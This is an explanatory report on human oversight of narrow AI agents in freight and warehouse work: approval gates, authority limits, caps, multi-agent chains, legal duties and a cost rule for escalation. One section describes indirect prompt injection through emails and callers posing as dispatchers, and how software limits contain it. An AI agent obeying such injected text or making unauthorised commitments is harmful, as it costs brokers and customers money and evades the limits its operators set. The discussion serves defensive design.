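# Human escalation and oversight for narrow AI agents in freight and warehouse operations

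## What operations agents do and where people come in

Moving goods takes a lot of clerical work. For each load, someone has to agree a price, enter an order, find a truck, book a time at both docks, check that the freight actually left, and send a bill. Much of this still happens by phone and email between companies that do not share a computer system. Since about 2023, freight brokers, carriers and warehouses have been giving some of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can process an email or hold a phone conversation and then act on the result, for instance by booking an appointment. The agents finish many cases alone, and staff handle the rest. How a company sets up its agents determines which cases go to staff and what staff can still do about them.

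### From quote to invoice, and from shelf to truck

A shipper is a business with goods to send, and a carrier runs the trucks. Often a freight broker or third-party logistics provider (3PL) sells the move to the shipper and buys it from a carrier. The process begins with a quote. If the shipper accepts the price, it tenders the load, meaning it orders a pickup. In Zipline Logistics' guide for its customers, *How a Freight Broker Works; Step by Step “Life of a Load”*, the shipper does this by phone or email. The broker then finds a carrier, books dock appointments and dispatches the truck.

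At pickup, the driver signs the bill of lading, the document that lists the freight and travels with it. GSA's *Execute the shipment*, a US government guide for agencies that send freight, says the receiver should inspect the cargo while the driver is still there and write any loss, shortage or damage on the paperwork before signing. The signed copy is the carrier's proof of delivery. Once it has this proof, the carrier bills the broker, the broker bills the shipper, and someone checks the charges against what the parties agreed.

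Larger companies replace many of the calls with standard, numbered electronic messages. *EDI Shipping*, a list of these messages from the trucking company Old Dominion, covers most stages of a load: a 204 requests the pickup, a 990 accepts or rejects the request, a 211 carries the bill-of-lading details, a 214 gives the shipment's status and a 210 is the invoice. Best Buy's *Transportation Carrier Shipment Status Message* tells the retailer's carriers how to use the 214. A carrier that combines several shippers' freight sends one code when the goods leave the pickup location, another with the estimated delivery date, more at each terminal along the route, and a last one at the receiver's site. If the departure code doesn't arrive, the broker has no confirmation of the pickup and can't tell from the screen whether no truck came or the truck came and nobody sent the message.

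That screen belongs to a transportation management system (TMS), the software a company uses to plan loads, tender them to carriers, log status events and track charges. Warehouses use a warehouse management system (WMS), which records the goods in stock and the locations where they can be stored. Staff count and inspect goods at the receiving dock and put them away, and the WMS records the location. When a customer orders, the WMS checks the stock and turns the order into a pick list. A worker collects the items, someone checks and packs them, and they go out to a truck, where the freight process takes over. Both systems hold only what a person, a scanner or another company reported, so a WMS can show twelve cartons on an empty shelf because someone put them one bay over.

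An exception is a shipment, order or item that departs from the planned process. Exceptions can arise at every step: a tender with no weight, a missed pickup, a damaged carton at receiving, a short count at the shelf, a delivery to a warehouse that closed at noon. Many incur a charge. GSA lists charges for detention (the truck waited beyond its free time), redelivery (the carrier could not deliver and has to come back) and reweighing (the shipper gave the wrong weight).

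### Narrow agents

A narrow agent is an AI system that does one bounded operational job using a short list of permitted actions. By June 2025, C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, had more than 30 such agents at work. The company describes one that sends price quotes in 32 seconds, one that turns emailed tenders into about 5,500 truckload orders a day, one that sets over 3,000 appointments a day, and one that assigns freight the class that helps determine its price (C.H. Robinson, 2025). It estimates that the order agent saves 600 hours of labour a day, or between six and seven minutes per order. None of these jobs is hard for a trained clerk, but the volume is high and speed matters. In *Tech leaders argue AI’s real future Is task augmentation, not mass layoffs*, Herrera (2026) reports the chief executive's account that staff used to take up to 20 minutes over a quote and answered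 only 60% of requests, while the agent answers all of them.

Companies automated freight paperwork with fixed rules long before language models existed. A typical rule emails the carrier if no pickup message has arrived by 6 p.m. Such a rule is inexpensive and does the same thing every time, but it can't handle a reply saying that the driver waited an hour and gave up. An agent can read that reply and infer that the freight is probably still on the dock. Johnson (2025) reported in the Journal of Commerce that Jason Traff, who heads the software company Shipwell, made a similar distinction. Traff said agents are good at adapting to new variables, while AI-based workflow automation does best with patterns and complex sets of rules.

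Mark Albrecht, C.H. Robinson's vice president for AI, says that earlier generations of AI let the company automate at most 50–60% of a process, while agents routinely pass 90% (*How AI Is Transforming Logistics Operations*, in the trade newspaper Transport Topics, 2026). The company reports a smaller gain in freight classification, where the automated share of orders rose from 50% to a little over 75%.

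A general assistant such as a chatbot could attempt any of these jobs. A clerk might ask it to draft an email to a carrier, then read the draft and decide whether to send it. The clerk's next request might be about a customs form. A narrow agent's output takes effect without human review unless the company assigns someone to check it first. But the agent's job is small enough that staff can list every action it can take, measure how often each one was right, and block those it should never take.

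### Three places for a person

An agent's operators are the staff who work alongside it and can correct or overrule it. A company can have them approve each action in advance, handle only the cases the agent hands over, or review the results afterwards.

With prior approval, every action waits at an approval gate until an operator, called the reviewer, permits it. A wrong action is carried out only if the reviewer misses it, but the company pays for someone to review every case, including the many in which there is nothing to decide.

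With escalation, the agent acts alone until it reaches a case it should not settle, then stops and passes that case to a reviewer to decide. This saves money because people see only a fraction of the work. The main weakness is that the agent can misjudge which cases to escalate. If it takes a wrong action without escalating, the result is a silent error, which may surface only when a customer complains or a truck arrives for freight that left the day before.

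With later review, the agent acts on everything, and a person checks the results, or a sample of them, after the actions take effect. This suits actions that staff can undo before they do much harm, such as setting a delivery date, which they can correct the same evening if it is wrong. It suits dispatching drivers less well, because staff can't recover the hours a driver has spent going to an empty dock.

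The three are easy to combine. An agent might record pickups alone and wait for approval before it rebooks anything above a certain price, while a supervisor listens to fifty of its calls a week. Authority limits are bounds that the surrounding software enforces on what an agent can do alone.

The trade's vocabulary does little to distinguish these arrangements. C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI*, a slide presentation from May 2026, uses "human in the loop" for two different roles. In price quoting, it means account staff who give feedback to refine an agent that emails quotes to customers automatically. In missed pickups, it means staff who take over exceptions. Anyone judging such a system therefore has to find out what the agent can do before a person sees the case.

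### Missed pickups at C.H. Robinson

In January 2026, C.H. Robinson announced AI agents for missed pickups in less-than-truckload (LTL) shipping, where one truck collects freight from up to 20 shippers and takes it to a terminal, and other trucks carry it onward. If a truck gets stuck in traffic or arrives before the freight is ready, another has to come the next day, which can also delay other shippers' goods. The company said its teams had previously spent over half the day checking carrier websites, making phone calls, recording updates and notifying customers. If they couldn't find out what had happened, they tendered the shipment again, and the carrier would send a truck, often for freight that still wasn't ready or had already gone.

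The process now begins when an LTL shipment is missing its pickup confirmation. One agent calls the carrier to ask whether the shipment was picked up the day before. The diagram in C.H. Robinson's slides shows three possible answers: yes, with a time; no, because the product was not ready; and "other". A second agent then decides the next step. In the diagram, tracking information goes into the system and exceptions go to a person. The two agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once.

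Most of the difficulty comes from answers classed as "other". A dispatcher might say that the driver took four of the six pallets, that the shipment number does not exist, or that someone should call back after lunch. Unlike a clear yes or "not ready", these answers do not point to a small set of actions, so much depends on how the second agent sorts them. Even a plain yes can mislead if the dispatcher was looking at the wrong shipment.

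C.H. Robinson reports that it has automated 95% of checks on missed LTL pickups, saved over 350 hours of manual work a day, and cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. It also says it resolves "hundreds of shipments a day". If that means fewer than a thousand, the saving is more than 21 minutes per shipment. That is long for a phone call, but the old routine also included the website, the record and the notice to the customer. The fall in return trips is the most informative of the three figures because it concerns trucks on the road. However, it is hard to credit to the agents' decisions alone, because the company gave no comparison group and was also sending carriers daily data on missed pickups, which they used to improve their scheduling.

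The 95% is an automation rate, meaning the share of checks completed without a person, whether or not they reached the right answer. None of these figures measures how often the agents made mistakes, such as recording a pickup that never happened or rebooking freight that was already on a truck. Staff may also have to deal with more than 5% of missed pickups, because a finished check can still leave somebody with a decision to make.

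The omission matters more as volumes grow. Johnson quotes the company's technology chief as saying that another of its agents captured 318,000 tracking updates from one type of phone call in September 2025. A second agent enters those updates on the platform, which uses them to predict arrival times. If one update in a hundred were wrong, people would be planning around more than 3,000 bad records from that month.

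### DHL's calls and the MIT survey

DHL Supply Chain, DHL's contract-logistics division, uses agents from the startup HappyRobot. The agents work by phone and email, scheduling appointments, making follow-up calls to drivers and handling high-priority warehouse coordination (DHL, 2025). DHL says the deployments "target" hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of voice minutes a year, so these figures describe the size of the job rather than the work completed. DHL also reports less manual effort and faster responses but doesn't give amounts.

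Appointment calls suit a narrow agent well because the two parties need to agree on a time, few outcomes are possible, and people dislike the task. Jennifer Miller, a vice president at DHL Supply Chain, called it "soul-crushing work", Transport Topics reported. In the same article, Pablo Palafox, HappyRobot's chief executive, said the agents can "raise their hand" and ask for human help when they do not know how to solve a problem. This arrangement rests on the large assumption that an agent can detect its own failures. An agent that misunderstands a call without detecting the error will not escalate it. Miller does not expect exceptions to disappear, and DHL wants its staff to spend more of their time on them.

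In November 2026, the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics and Mecalux, a supplier of warehouse equipment and software, published a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries. According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026), 57% of organisations expected AI to be making more than a quarter of the day-to-day decisions in their warehouses without human involvement by 2028, as did 70% of companies that had fully integrated the technology. These expectations rest on little experience, since about three in four applications had been at their current stage of deployment for less than a year.

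The answers about current practice are more useful. Agents made decisions without human approval on inventory movements in 51% of the use cases and on data corrections in 42%. Only 22% of use cases allowed them to make commitments to customers, and 12% to make financial decisions. This order makes sense if companies give agents more freedom where mistakes are easier to reverse, since a worker can move a pallet again but a promise to a customer is awkward to withdraw. By that standard, C.H. Robinson's quoting agent has unusually wide freedom because it emails prices directly to customers, although freight brokers may judge this differently from warehouse managers.

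The most common form of oversight in the survey was "human-on-the-loop", in which AI operates within defined limits while employees monitor it and can step in. This falls somewhere between escalation and later review, and it works only if someone is watching. Maritime Logistics Professional reports that 81% of agent applications achieved at least moderate improvement in their target metrics, but only 36% had significant gains that were quantified and documented. Organisations with comprehensive, actively enforced AI governance reported such gains about twice as often (46% against 23%). The survey report presents this as an association, which could well arise because organisations that enforce their rules also keep better records.

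### An invented example

An outsider cannot tell from C.H. Robinson's and DHL's figures whether either company has divided the work well. That requires error rates and costs, so the example here uses invented ones, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy. The job in the example resembles C.H. Robinson's.

A broker has about 1,000 shipments a day that lack a pickup confirmation. A narrow agent phones the carrier about each one and either records the pickup or rebooks the shipment. About 700 of these cases are routine, meaning the dispatcher finds the shipment and gives a clear answer. Another 200 are harder, for example because the dispatcher is unsure of the time or has two shipments from the same address. The last 100 are unusual, like the case of the four pallets out of six. The agent takes the right action in 98% of the routine cases, 92% of the harder ones and 70% of the unusual ones. Having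 a person review a case takes 8 minutes and costs $4. A wrong action costs $40, whether it sends a truck unnecessarily or leaves freight on a dock while everyone believes it is moving.

| Cases | Per day | Agent right | Wrong actions per day | Cost of wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 98% | 14 | $560 |
| Harder | 200 | 92% | 16 | $640 |
| Unusual | 100 | 70% | 30 | $1,200 |
| All | 1,000 | 94% | 60 | $2,400 |

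With no human review, the agent makes 60 mistakes a day, and half of them come from a tenth of the cases. Having a person review every case would cost $4,000 a day and take about 133 hours, a full day's work for about 17 people. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, the broker would spend $1,600 a day more on review than the errors cost it. The broker would do better to send only some cases to people. But the calls do not arrive sorted into the three groups, and a pickup the agent recorded wrongly looks the same in the TMS as one it recorded correctly.

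## Choosing which actions the agent may take alone

The broker in the example can list everything the agent might do after a call, even though it can't predict which of its 1,000 calls will go wrong. The list is short, and the actions on it differ greatly in how much harm they can do. A clumsy note on a shipment wastes a minute of a clerk's time, while a load given to the wrong carrier can end in a theft or a crash. The broker can therefore decide before the agent's first call which actions it may take alone, which must wait at an approval gate, and which it may not take at all.

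### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions should cover the job as clerks do it now, with an entry for every step that looks something up, changes a record or tells somebody something. Clerks tend to leave out steps they no longer notice, such as ringing the customer to apologise, and sitting beside one for a day helps to catch these. Each entry needs a single verb, as in "record a pickup time". "Sort out the missed pickup" is too broad because it covers half a dozen actions.

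The designer then rates each action for reversibility, cost, delay and commitment. Reversibility usually has a time limit. For example, staff can cancel a rebooking only until the driver sets out.

The designer should estimate the cost of a wrong action in dollars, even roughly, to compare it with the cost of review. In the example, a review costs $4 and the agent is wrong in 6% of cases. If reviewers caught every mistake, reviewing every instance of an action would save money once the average mistake cost more than about $67 ($4 ÷ 0.06). For an action the agent gets wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is $200. The average cost can be low even when a rare mistake would be disastrous, so an action that could injure someone needs human approval whatever its average cost.

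Delay is the time before an error shows. A wrong dock appointment is discovered when the warehouse turns the truck away, but a wrong freight class may not show until an invoice arrives three weeks later. An agent that got five classes wrong every working day would have made about 75 mistakes by then. Staff need to check early for errors that are slow to show, even when each one is easy to correct.

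An action commits the firm if an outsider will rely on it. Once a carrier has accepted a broker's booking, or a customer has a delivery date in writing, they plan around that commitment, and the broker needs their consent to change it.

These ratings sort the actions into five classes, each with a default arrangement.

| Class | Example | Default arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up a shipment | The agent acts alone and the system keeps a log |
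| Draft | Write an email to a customer | The agent writes, a person sends |
| Reversible change | Record a pickup time | The agent acts alone within limits, and staff check a sample afterwards |
| Commitment | Book a truck at a price | The agent acts alone up to a set amount, with an approval gate above it |
| Irreversible act | Release freight to a driver | Approval gate every time, or staff only |

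Companies in the MIT survey had granted freedom in roughly this order. An action that fits two classes should follow the rules for the more serious one. A designer can sometimes move an action into a milder class by changing when it takes effect. If the system holds the agent's rebookings until 5 p.m. and then sends them together, staff can cancel any of them before then at no cost. However, the carrier may have filled its trucks by that time.

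The limits on what an agent may do alone can vary within a company. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, treats autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and tool.

### The missed-pickup agent

The next table rates the actions in the missed-pickup job. It includes some that the agent in the example doesn't take, because a clerk with the same job would take them and someone will eventually propose adding them to the agent's job.

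| Action | Can staff undo it? | Cost if wrong | When an error shows | Binds the broker? | Class | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the shipment | Nothing to undo | Almost nothing | During the call | No | Read | Alone |
| Ask the carrier what happened | Nothing to undo | A wasted call | During the call | Only if the agent agrees to something | Read | Alone, with no power to agree terms |
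| Record a pickup | Yes, until others rely on it | $40 | A day or more later | No | Reversible change | Alone; staff check a sample next morning |
| Rebook, same carrier and rate | Until the driver sets out | $40 | Next day | Yes | Commitment | Alone, up to an hourly cap |
| Rebook at a higher price | Only if the carrier agrees | $40 plus the extra charge | At invoicing | Yes | Commitment | Approval gate |
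| Write to the customer with a new delivery date | Yes, until someone sends it | Depends on the customer | On the delivery date | Once sent | Draft | Agent writes, clerk sends |
| Cancel the shipment | No, once the carrier resells the space | Possibly the customer | Within days | Yes | Irreversible act | Staff only |

A wrong pickup record and a wrong rebooking both cost $40, but they need different treatment. The broker learns of a wrong rebooking the next day, when a driver arrives for freight that isn't there, but nobody reports a wrong pickup record because a confirmed shipment drops off the list of problems. The broker could have a clerk compare a sample of pickup records each morning with the carrier's tracking messages, since freight that left should have been scanned at a terminal by then.

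The phone call is hard to classify because it gathers information, as reading does, but may also lead the agent to agree to something. If a dispatcher offers to send a truck tomorrow for another $90 and the agent says yes, it has arguably made a commitment without accessing any system.

### Carriers, rates and stock

Carrier selection involves several decisions. Searching for available trucks and ranking them only requires reading information. Offering the load to a carrier the broker already uses is a commitment, which the agent can make alone under a price ceiling. Taking on a new carrier is closer to an irreversible act, because if the carrier is a thief or runs unsafe trucks, the broker may not find out until the freight is gone or someone is hurt. It is sensible for people to decide which carriers go on the approved list and for the agent to choose from it. Software should recheck each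 carrier's safety rating and insurance at booking, since a carrier that passed in March may have lost its insurance by June.

In a rate negotiation, any offer the other side can accept is a commitment, but the financial risk is easy to limit. Suppose a customer pays a broker $2,000 for a load, carriers charge about $1,700 for similar loads, and the broker sets a ceiling of $1,800. An agent that negotiates badly every time then overpays by about $100 a load, or $10,000 a day on a hundred loads, and a manager can decide whether that risk is tolerable. The ceiling is better kept out of the model's instructions so that the agent can't reveal it. An agent that sells to shippers also needs a price floor to avoid quoting below cost. An agent that buys from carriers needs a floor below which it passes offers to a person, because a carrier that doesn't intend to deliver the load can underbid everyone.

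Staff can reverse a stock correction in seconds if the WMS keeps the old count, but the correction can trigger other actions automatically. If the agent sets the count for twelve missing cartons to zero, the WMS may cancel a customer's order and a purchasing system may buy twelve more, even though the originals are one bay over. The correction also removes the discrepancy that might have prompted someone to check for theft. So the agent might correct differences of up to $100 on its own, ask a worker to recount anything larger, and leave write-offs to a supervisor. It also needs a cap on the daily total, because forty small corrections could hide $4,000 of missing goods.

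### Putting the limits in software

A language model only produces text. When that text requests an action in an agreed format, a separate program reads the request and carries it out in the TMS. Zhou and colleagues call the software around the model a harness. They describe a mature harness as one that turns the model's free text into a structured request, checks the request against the agent's permissions, and rejects it or sends it back for revision if it fails. Authority limits belong in this check because the program applies the same test every time.

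Suppose the missed-pickup agent sends a request to rebook a shipment. The program first checks that rebooking is among the agent's tools, which are the actions it is permitted to take. It then checks that the shipment is among today's unconfirmed pickups, that the carrier is the one already assigned, and that the price is no higher than the agreed rate. If every check passes, the program books the truck and adds one to the hourly count. If only the price check fails, it holds the request for a reviewer. A request to cancel a shipment would fail the first check, because the agent has no tool for cancelling.

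The agent should also have its own login to the TMS, with permission to write only the fields it needs. A clerk's login would give it all of the clerk's permissions, including ones nobody thought about. With its own restricted login, the TMS still blocks a forbidden change if the harness has a bug, and the log shows which entries the agent made.

Caps on volume limit the loss from a fault that repeats. Suppose the agent makes 100 calls an hour and normally rebooks about 20 shipments, and a bad update makes it rebook every one. Over a day that would be 1,000 rebookings, costing up to $40,000. A cap of 40 an hour, after which the agent stops until someone has checked it, would limit the loss to $1,600. Zhou and colleagues list similar controls for agents in general, including maximum numbers of steps, cost ceilings and timeouts. They also describe layered settings, in which individual projects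 can't override the organisation's rules. A broker could use these to stop a branch office from raising its own spending cap.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets out six responses the software can give besides permitting or refusing an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If the agent asks to pay $20 over the ceiling, the software might modify the request to the ceiling price and let the agent offer that. If the carrier's insurance record hasn't loaded, the software might defer the booking until the record is available. Tallam also wants systems to fail closed, so that an action doesn't go ahead when a check can't run. This is right for booking a new carrier, but for recording pickups it could stop an afternoon's work over a minor outage. A broker might instead accept unchecked pickup records for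 an hour and review them later.

### Why a written instruction is weaker

Many limits could instead go into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each case. An instruction such as "Never agree to more than $250" takes a minute to write, and the model will usually follow it. But the model's output also depends on the shipment record, the email thread and whatever the dispatcher has just said, so nothing guarantees that it will follow the instruction every time. If it fails to do so in one case in a thousand, an agent handling 1,000 cases a day will break the limit about once a day.

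The gap widens when someone tries to make the agent fail. Freight attracts thieves, and brokers deal with strangers by phone and email all day. A caller can pose as a dispatcher and say that a manager has already approved a higher rate. An email can contain text addressed to the agent, which the model may follow as if the broker had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Tallam proposes limiting the effects of such messages without relying on anyone to recognise them. The agent can't carry out an injected instruction that requires authority it lacks, however persuasive the instruction is. For example, the missed-pickup agent can't change a carrier's bank details because it has no tool for doing so.

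This protection covers only actions outside the agent's permissions. If a caller falsely reports that freight has left, the agent is allowed to record the departure, so no limit in the software will block the false record. The broker needs evidence from other sources. For instance, it can have the agent call only the carrier's number on file and compare the agent's records with terminal scans.

Instructions also remain the main control over what an agent says. An agent can make a promise on the phone without using a tool, so the software has no action to block. A program can check an email before it is sent, but there is little time to check what the agent says during a live call. The broker can tell carriers that no booking is valid until they receive a written confirmation from the TMS, which should at least reduce misunderstandings.

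### Gates in practice

Builders seldom include an approval gate in the designs they publish. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which users automate work by connecting email, databases and language models in a diagram. They followed the paths from each language model for up to six steps, looking for an external action such as sending a message or adding a database entry, and recorded the steps in between.

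| What lies between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks or branching | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |

About 4% of the 4,268 templates in which the model's output could reach an external action included a human approval step between the two. That figure may be too high, because Tang and colleagues counted a template as human-gated if any one of its paths went through a person, even if others did not. Their method could also miss human review, since it required explicit signs of approval and would not detect a clerk who reads a draft in an email program before sending it. Public templates are often tutorials, and a design file doesn't show how a company runs its agents. Many external actions are also harmless,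 such as adding a line to a spreadsheet. The study therefore can't show that freight companies are careless, but a broker who starts from a public template will probably have to add a human approval step.

Automatic checks are more common, and one of the study's two detailed examples shows their limits. A language model extracts the amounts and names from an invoice. Code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. The automatic checks catch malformed and duplicate entries, but they may miss a plausible error, such as the model reading $1,520 as $1,250 on a new invoice.

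The other example has a proper gate. A model improves a submitted text and sends it to a reviewer by Slack or email. If the reviewer approves the text, it is published. If they reject it, it follows a separate path, and if they don't respond, it eventually goes to a manager. Designers easily forget that last case. In freight, if nobody approves a rebooking by evening, the shipment loses another day. Each gate needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds by then.

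*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes how such a pause works at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, where agents help run product recommendation systems. When a training job fails, a language model reads the logs, writes a diagnosis and proposes new settings. The software saves the job's full state in a database, sends an operator a card in the company chat app, and shuts down. If the operator approves, the software loads the saved state and restarts the training with the new settings. The operator can also reject the proposal or supply different settings. Approving the same card again has no effect, which in a freight version would prevent two supervisors from ordering two trucks by approving the same request. A freight version should also repeat its checks when it resumes, because the carrier's price may have changed during the pause.

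Ao and colleagues say they kept this human decision point because of two problems. Some of the model's diagnoses made sense in themselves but broke business rules that the agent had no access to. Operators also sometimes based decisions on things nobody had written down, such as an upcoming marketing campaign or a regulatory freeze. Both problems can arise in freight. The agent might rebook with a carrier that the broker stopped using last week over a billing dispute, or send a truck to a customer who has closed the dock for stocktaking.

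Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much in either case, because a model that lacks the relevant rule can be wrong with full confidence. Ao and colleagues therefore reject consulting a person only when confidence is low. Their other reason is accountability. They want a named person's approval on record for any change to shared systems, so that the company can trace a later incident to it. Their evidence is thin. They give no cases or counts for the two failures, and the trial of the cards covered 16 runs with test users, one of which ended with the card still unanswered. Their reasoning also assumes that the reviewer knows what the agent doesn't, but a clerk who hasn't heard about the billing dispute will approve the same truck. Requiring approval for every action also risks approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many harmless requests.

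Staff in one Tencent business set a weight for each item that influences how often customers see it. Ao and colleagues found that one item's effective weight was 67 times lower than the figure in the settings because a separate system had interfered. An authority limit could fail in the same way if the settings show $250 but the system enforces a different amount. Staff can test for this by submitting a request for $251 and checking whether the system blocks it.

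### Several narrow agents in a chain

One objection to this approach is that companies usually use more than one agent. If one agent's output starts the next, the chain can do things that nobody gave any single agent permission to do. Suppose one agent rebooks pickups for up to $250, another accepts extra charges of up to $150, and a third pays invoices of up to $500. A shipment that misses its pickup three days in a row could go through all three agents each day and cost a total of $1,200, without any action exceeding its limit or any person seeing it.

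Tallam regards this as the central weakness of ordinary access controls, which test one request at a time. Each step can be permitted even though no one authorised the combined result. The remedy is to set limits on the whole chain. In the example, the TMS could apply one $500 budget per shipment across all agents. The first day's $400 would pass, and the second day's rebooking would go to a reviewer.

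Tallam proposes that when agents delegate to one another, the last agent in the chain may do only what every earlier agent was also entitled to do. This prevents a deceived phone agent from getting a payment made through an agent with more authority. But if the agent that phones carriers has no authority to rebook, an agent acting on its behalf cannot rebook either, and the process stops. The broker would need a coordinating program that has both permissions and gives one to the calling agent and the other to the rebooking agent. Tallam also suggests rules that depend on what happened earlier in the session, for example barring an agent from sending anything outside the company after it has read confidential data.

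Tallam argues for these properties without formally proving them. In tests, the core program reduced authority correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision, so speed is not a problem. Nobody has yet tested the full design with live agents on a standard benchmark.

Limits on the chain work well for money, volume and permissions but do less about wrong information. Many agents never delegate to each other but read the same records, so the next agent treats an earlier one's error as fact. If three agents in a row are each right 98% of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes, the whole chain is right about 94% of the time. Sorting actions has to account for this too. Recording a pickup is reversible while only clerks read the record, but once another agent uses it to invoice the customer, the entry leads directly to a commitment and the broker should rate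 it again. It also helps if an agent checks the key fact at its source, such as the carrier's own tracking message, before committing the firm.

### What the law requires

Most freight decisions concern companies, and the main legal question is who pays when a decision goes wrong. The law treats decisions about individual workers differently, particularly in Europe, where several laws require a person to be involved.

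The EU AI Act classes some AI used to manage workers as high-risk, including systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or evaluate performance. The missed-pickup agent falls outside this category. A warehouse agent that assigns picks according to each worker's past speed is probably in it, and its user would then have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for this category as 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop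 on the Digital Omnibus*, so borderline cases may become clearer.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers individuals, including self-employed drivers, but not trucking companies. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A company can't avoid the article by adding a nominal approver. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over deactivating drivers' accounts because the company had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025,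 so a company that relies on an exception should check the text in force.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get their work through an app, such as couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also gives workers access to human review of significant automated decisions and a way to contest them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The directive could well cover a delivery platform that dispatches individual van drivers, but probably not a broker that buys only from trucking companies. Only four EU countries met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write it into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli,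 *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). In most of the other countries, platforms don't yet have to comply, but anyone designing a dispatch agent now should expect that they will.

Where the law lets an agent decide, the firm is generally still responsible for the result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a bereaved traveller rather than a carrier's dispatcher. Still, a broker whose phone agent misstates a price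 or a delivery date would be unwise to count on blaming the software.

The stakes are far higher in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously on 14 May 2026. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026) reports that Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck struck his tractor-trailer, and that the broker C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's carrier. Montgomery argued that the broker knew or should have known that the carrier was dangerous, because of its poor federal safety rating. Lower courts had dismissed the claim under a federal law that blocks many state rules on trucking prices, routes and services. The Supreme Court held that the law's safety exception allows such claims. Justice Barrett's opinion, quoted in CDLLife's *Supreme Court rules that freight brokers can be held accountable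 for negligence*, refers to a duty of "ordinary care in selecting a carrier".

In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether C.H. Robinson had been careless. Brokers aren't automatically liable for crashes, and the reinsurer Gen Re notes in *The Supreme Court Opened the Door to New Risks for Freight Brokers* that the ruling leaves open what reasonable care involves. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence emphasises reasonable vetting and whether the broker's choice caused the accident, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026).

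The ruling does not require a person to choose the carrier. But a broker whose agent books a poorly rated carrier because it was $80 cheaper would struggle to show ordinary care, and the agent might make the same choice hundreds of times before anyone noticed. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to set a reasonable selection policy and document their vetting. For an agent, the policy can be a rule in the booking software that blocks carriers below a certain rating and sends doubtful ones to a reviewer. The log should record the carrier's rating and insurance status at booking, the rule that allowed the carrier, and the name of anyone who made an exception.

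## Setting the rule for handing a case to a person

Authority limits apply no matter how sure the agent is, so when every action is permitted, they can't determine which cases should go to a person. The missed-pickup agent still needs a rule for when to go ahead and when to hand the case over. The simplest rule compares the average cost of the two choices.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right, r the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong action. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If it escalates to a reviewer who is always right, the cost is r. Escalating is cheaper when r < (1 − p) × w, which rearranges to:

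**p < 1 − r/w**

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, which in the example is 1 − 4/40, or 90%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent's estimates of p are accurate.

Letting the agent act costs an average of $0.80 on a routine case (2% of $40), $3.20 on a harder one and $12 on an unusual one. Only the unusual cases cost more than the $4 review. If the broker escalates only those 100, it pays $400 for reviews and $1,200 for the 30 mistakes that remain in the other two groups. The total is $1,600 a day, compared with $2,400 for acting on everything and $4,000 for reviewing everything. Escalating the 200 harder cases as well would be needless and would raise the total to $1,760, because the broker would spend $800 on reviews to prevent $640 of errors.

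Few brokers know what a wrong action costs them to within a few dollars, but that doesn't matter much here. If a review costs $4, any error cost between about $14 and $50 puts the threshold between 70% and 92%, and anywhere in that range it separates the same groups. If an error costs more than $50, the harder cases should go to people too.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The rule so far assumes a flawless reviewer. Suppose instead that reviewers decide wrongly in a fraction e of cases, and that their mistakes also cost w. An escalation then costs r + e × w, and it is worth making when (1 − p) × w is larger than that. The threshold becomes:

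**p < 1 − r/w − e**

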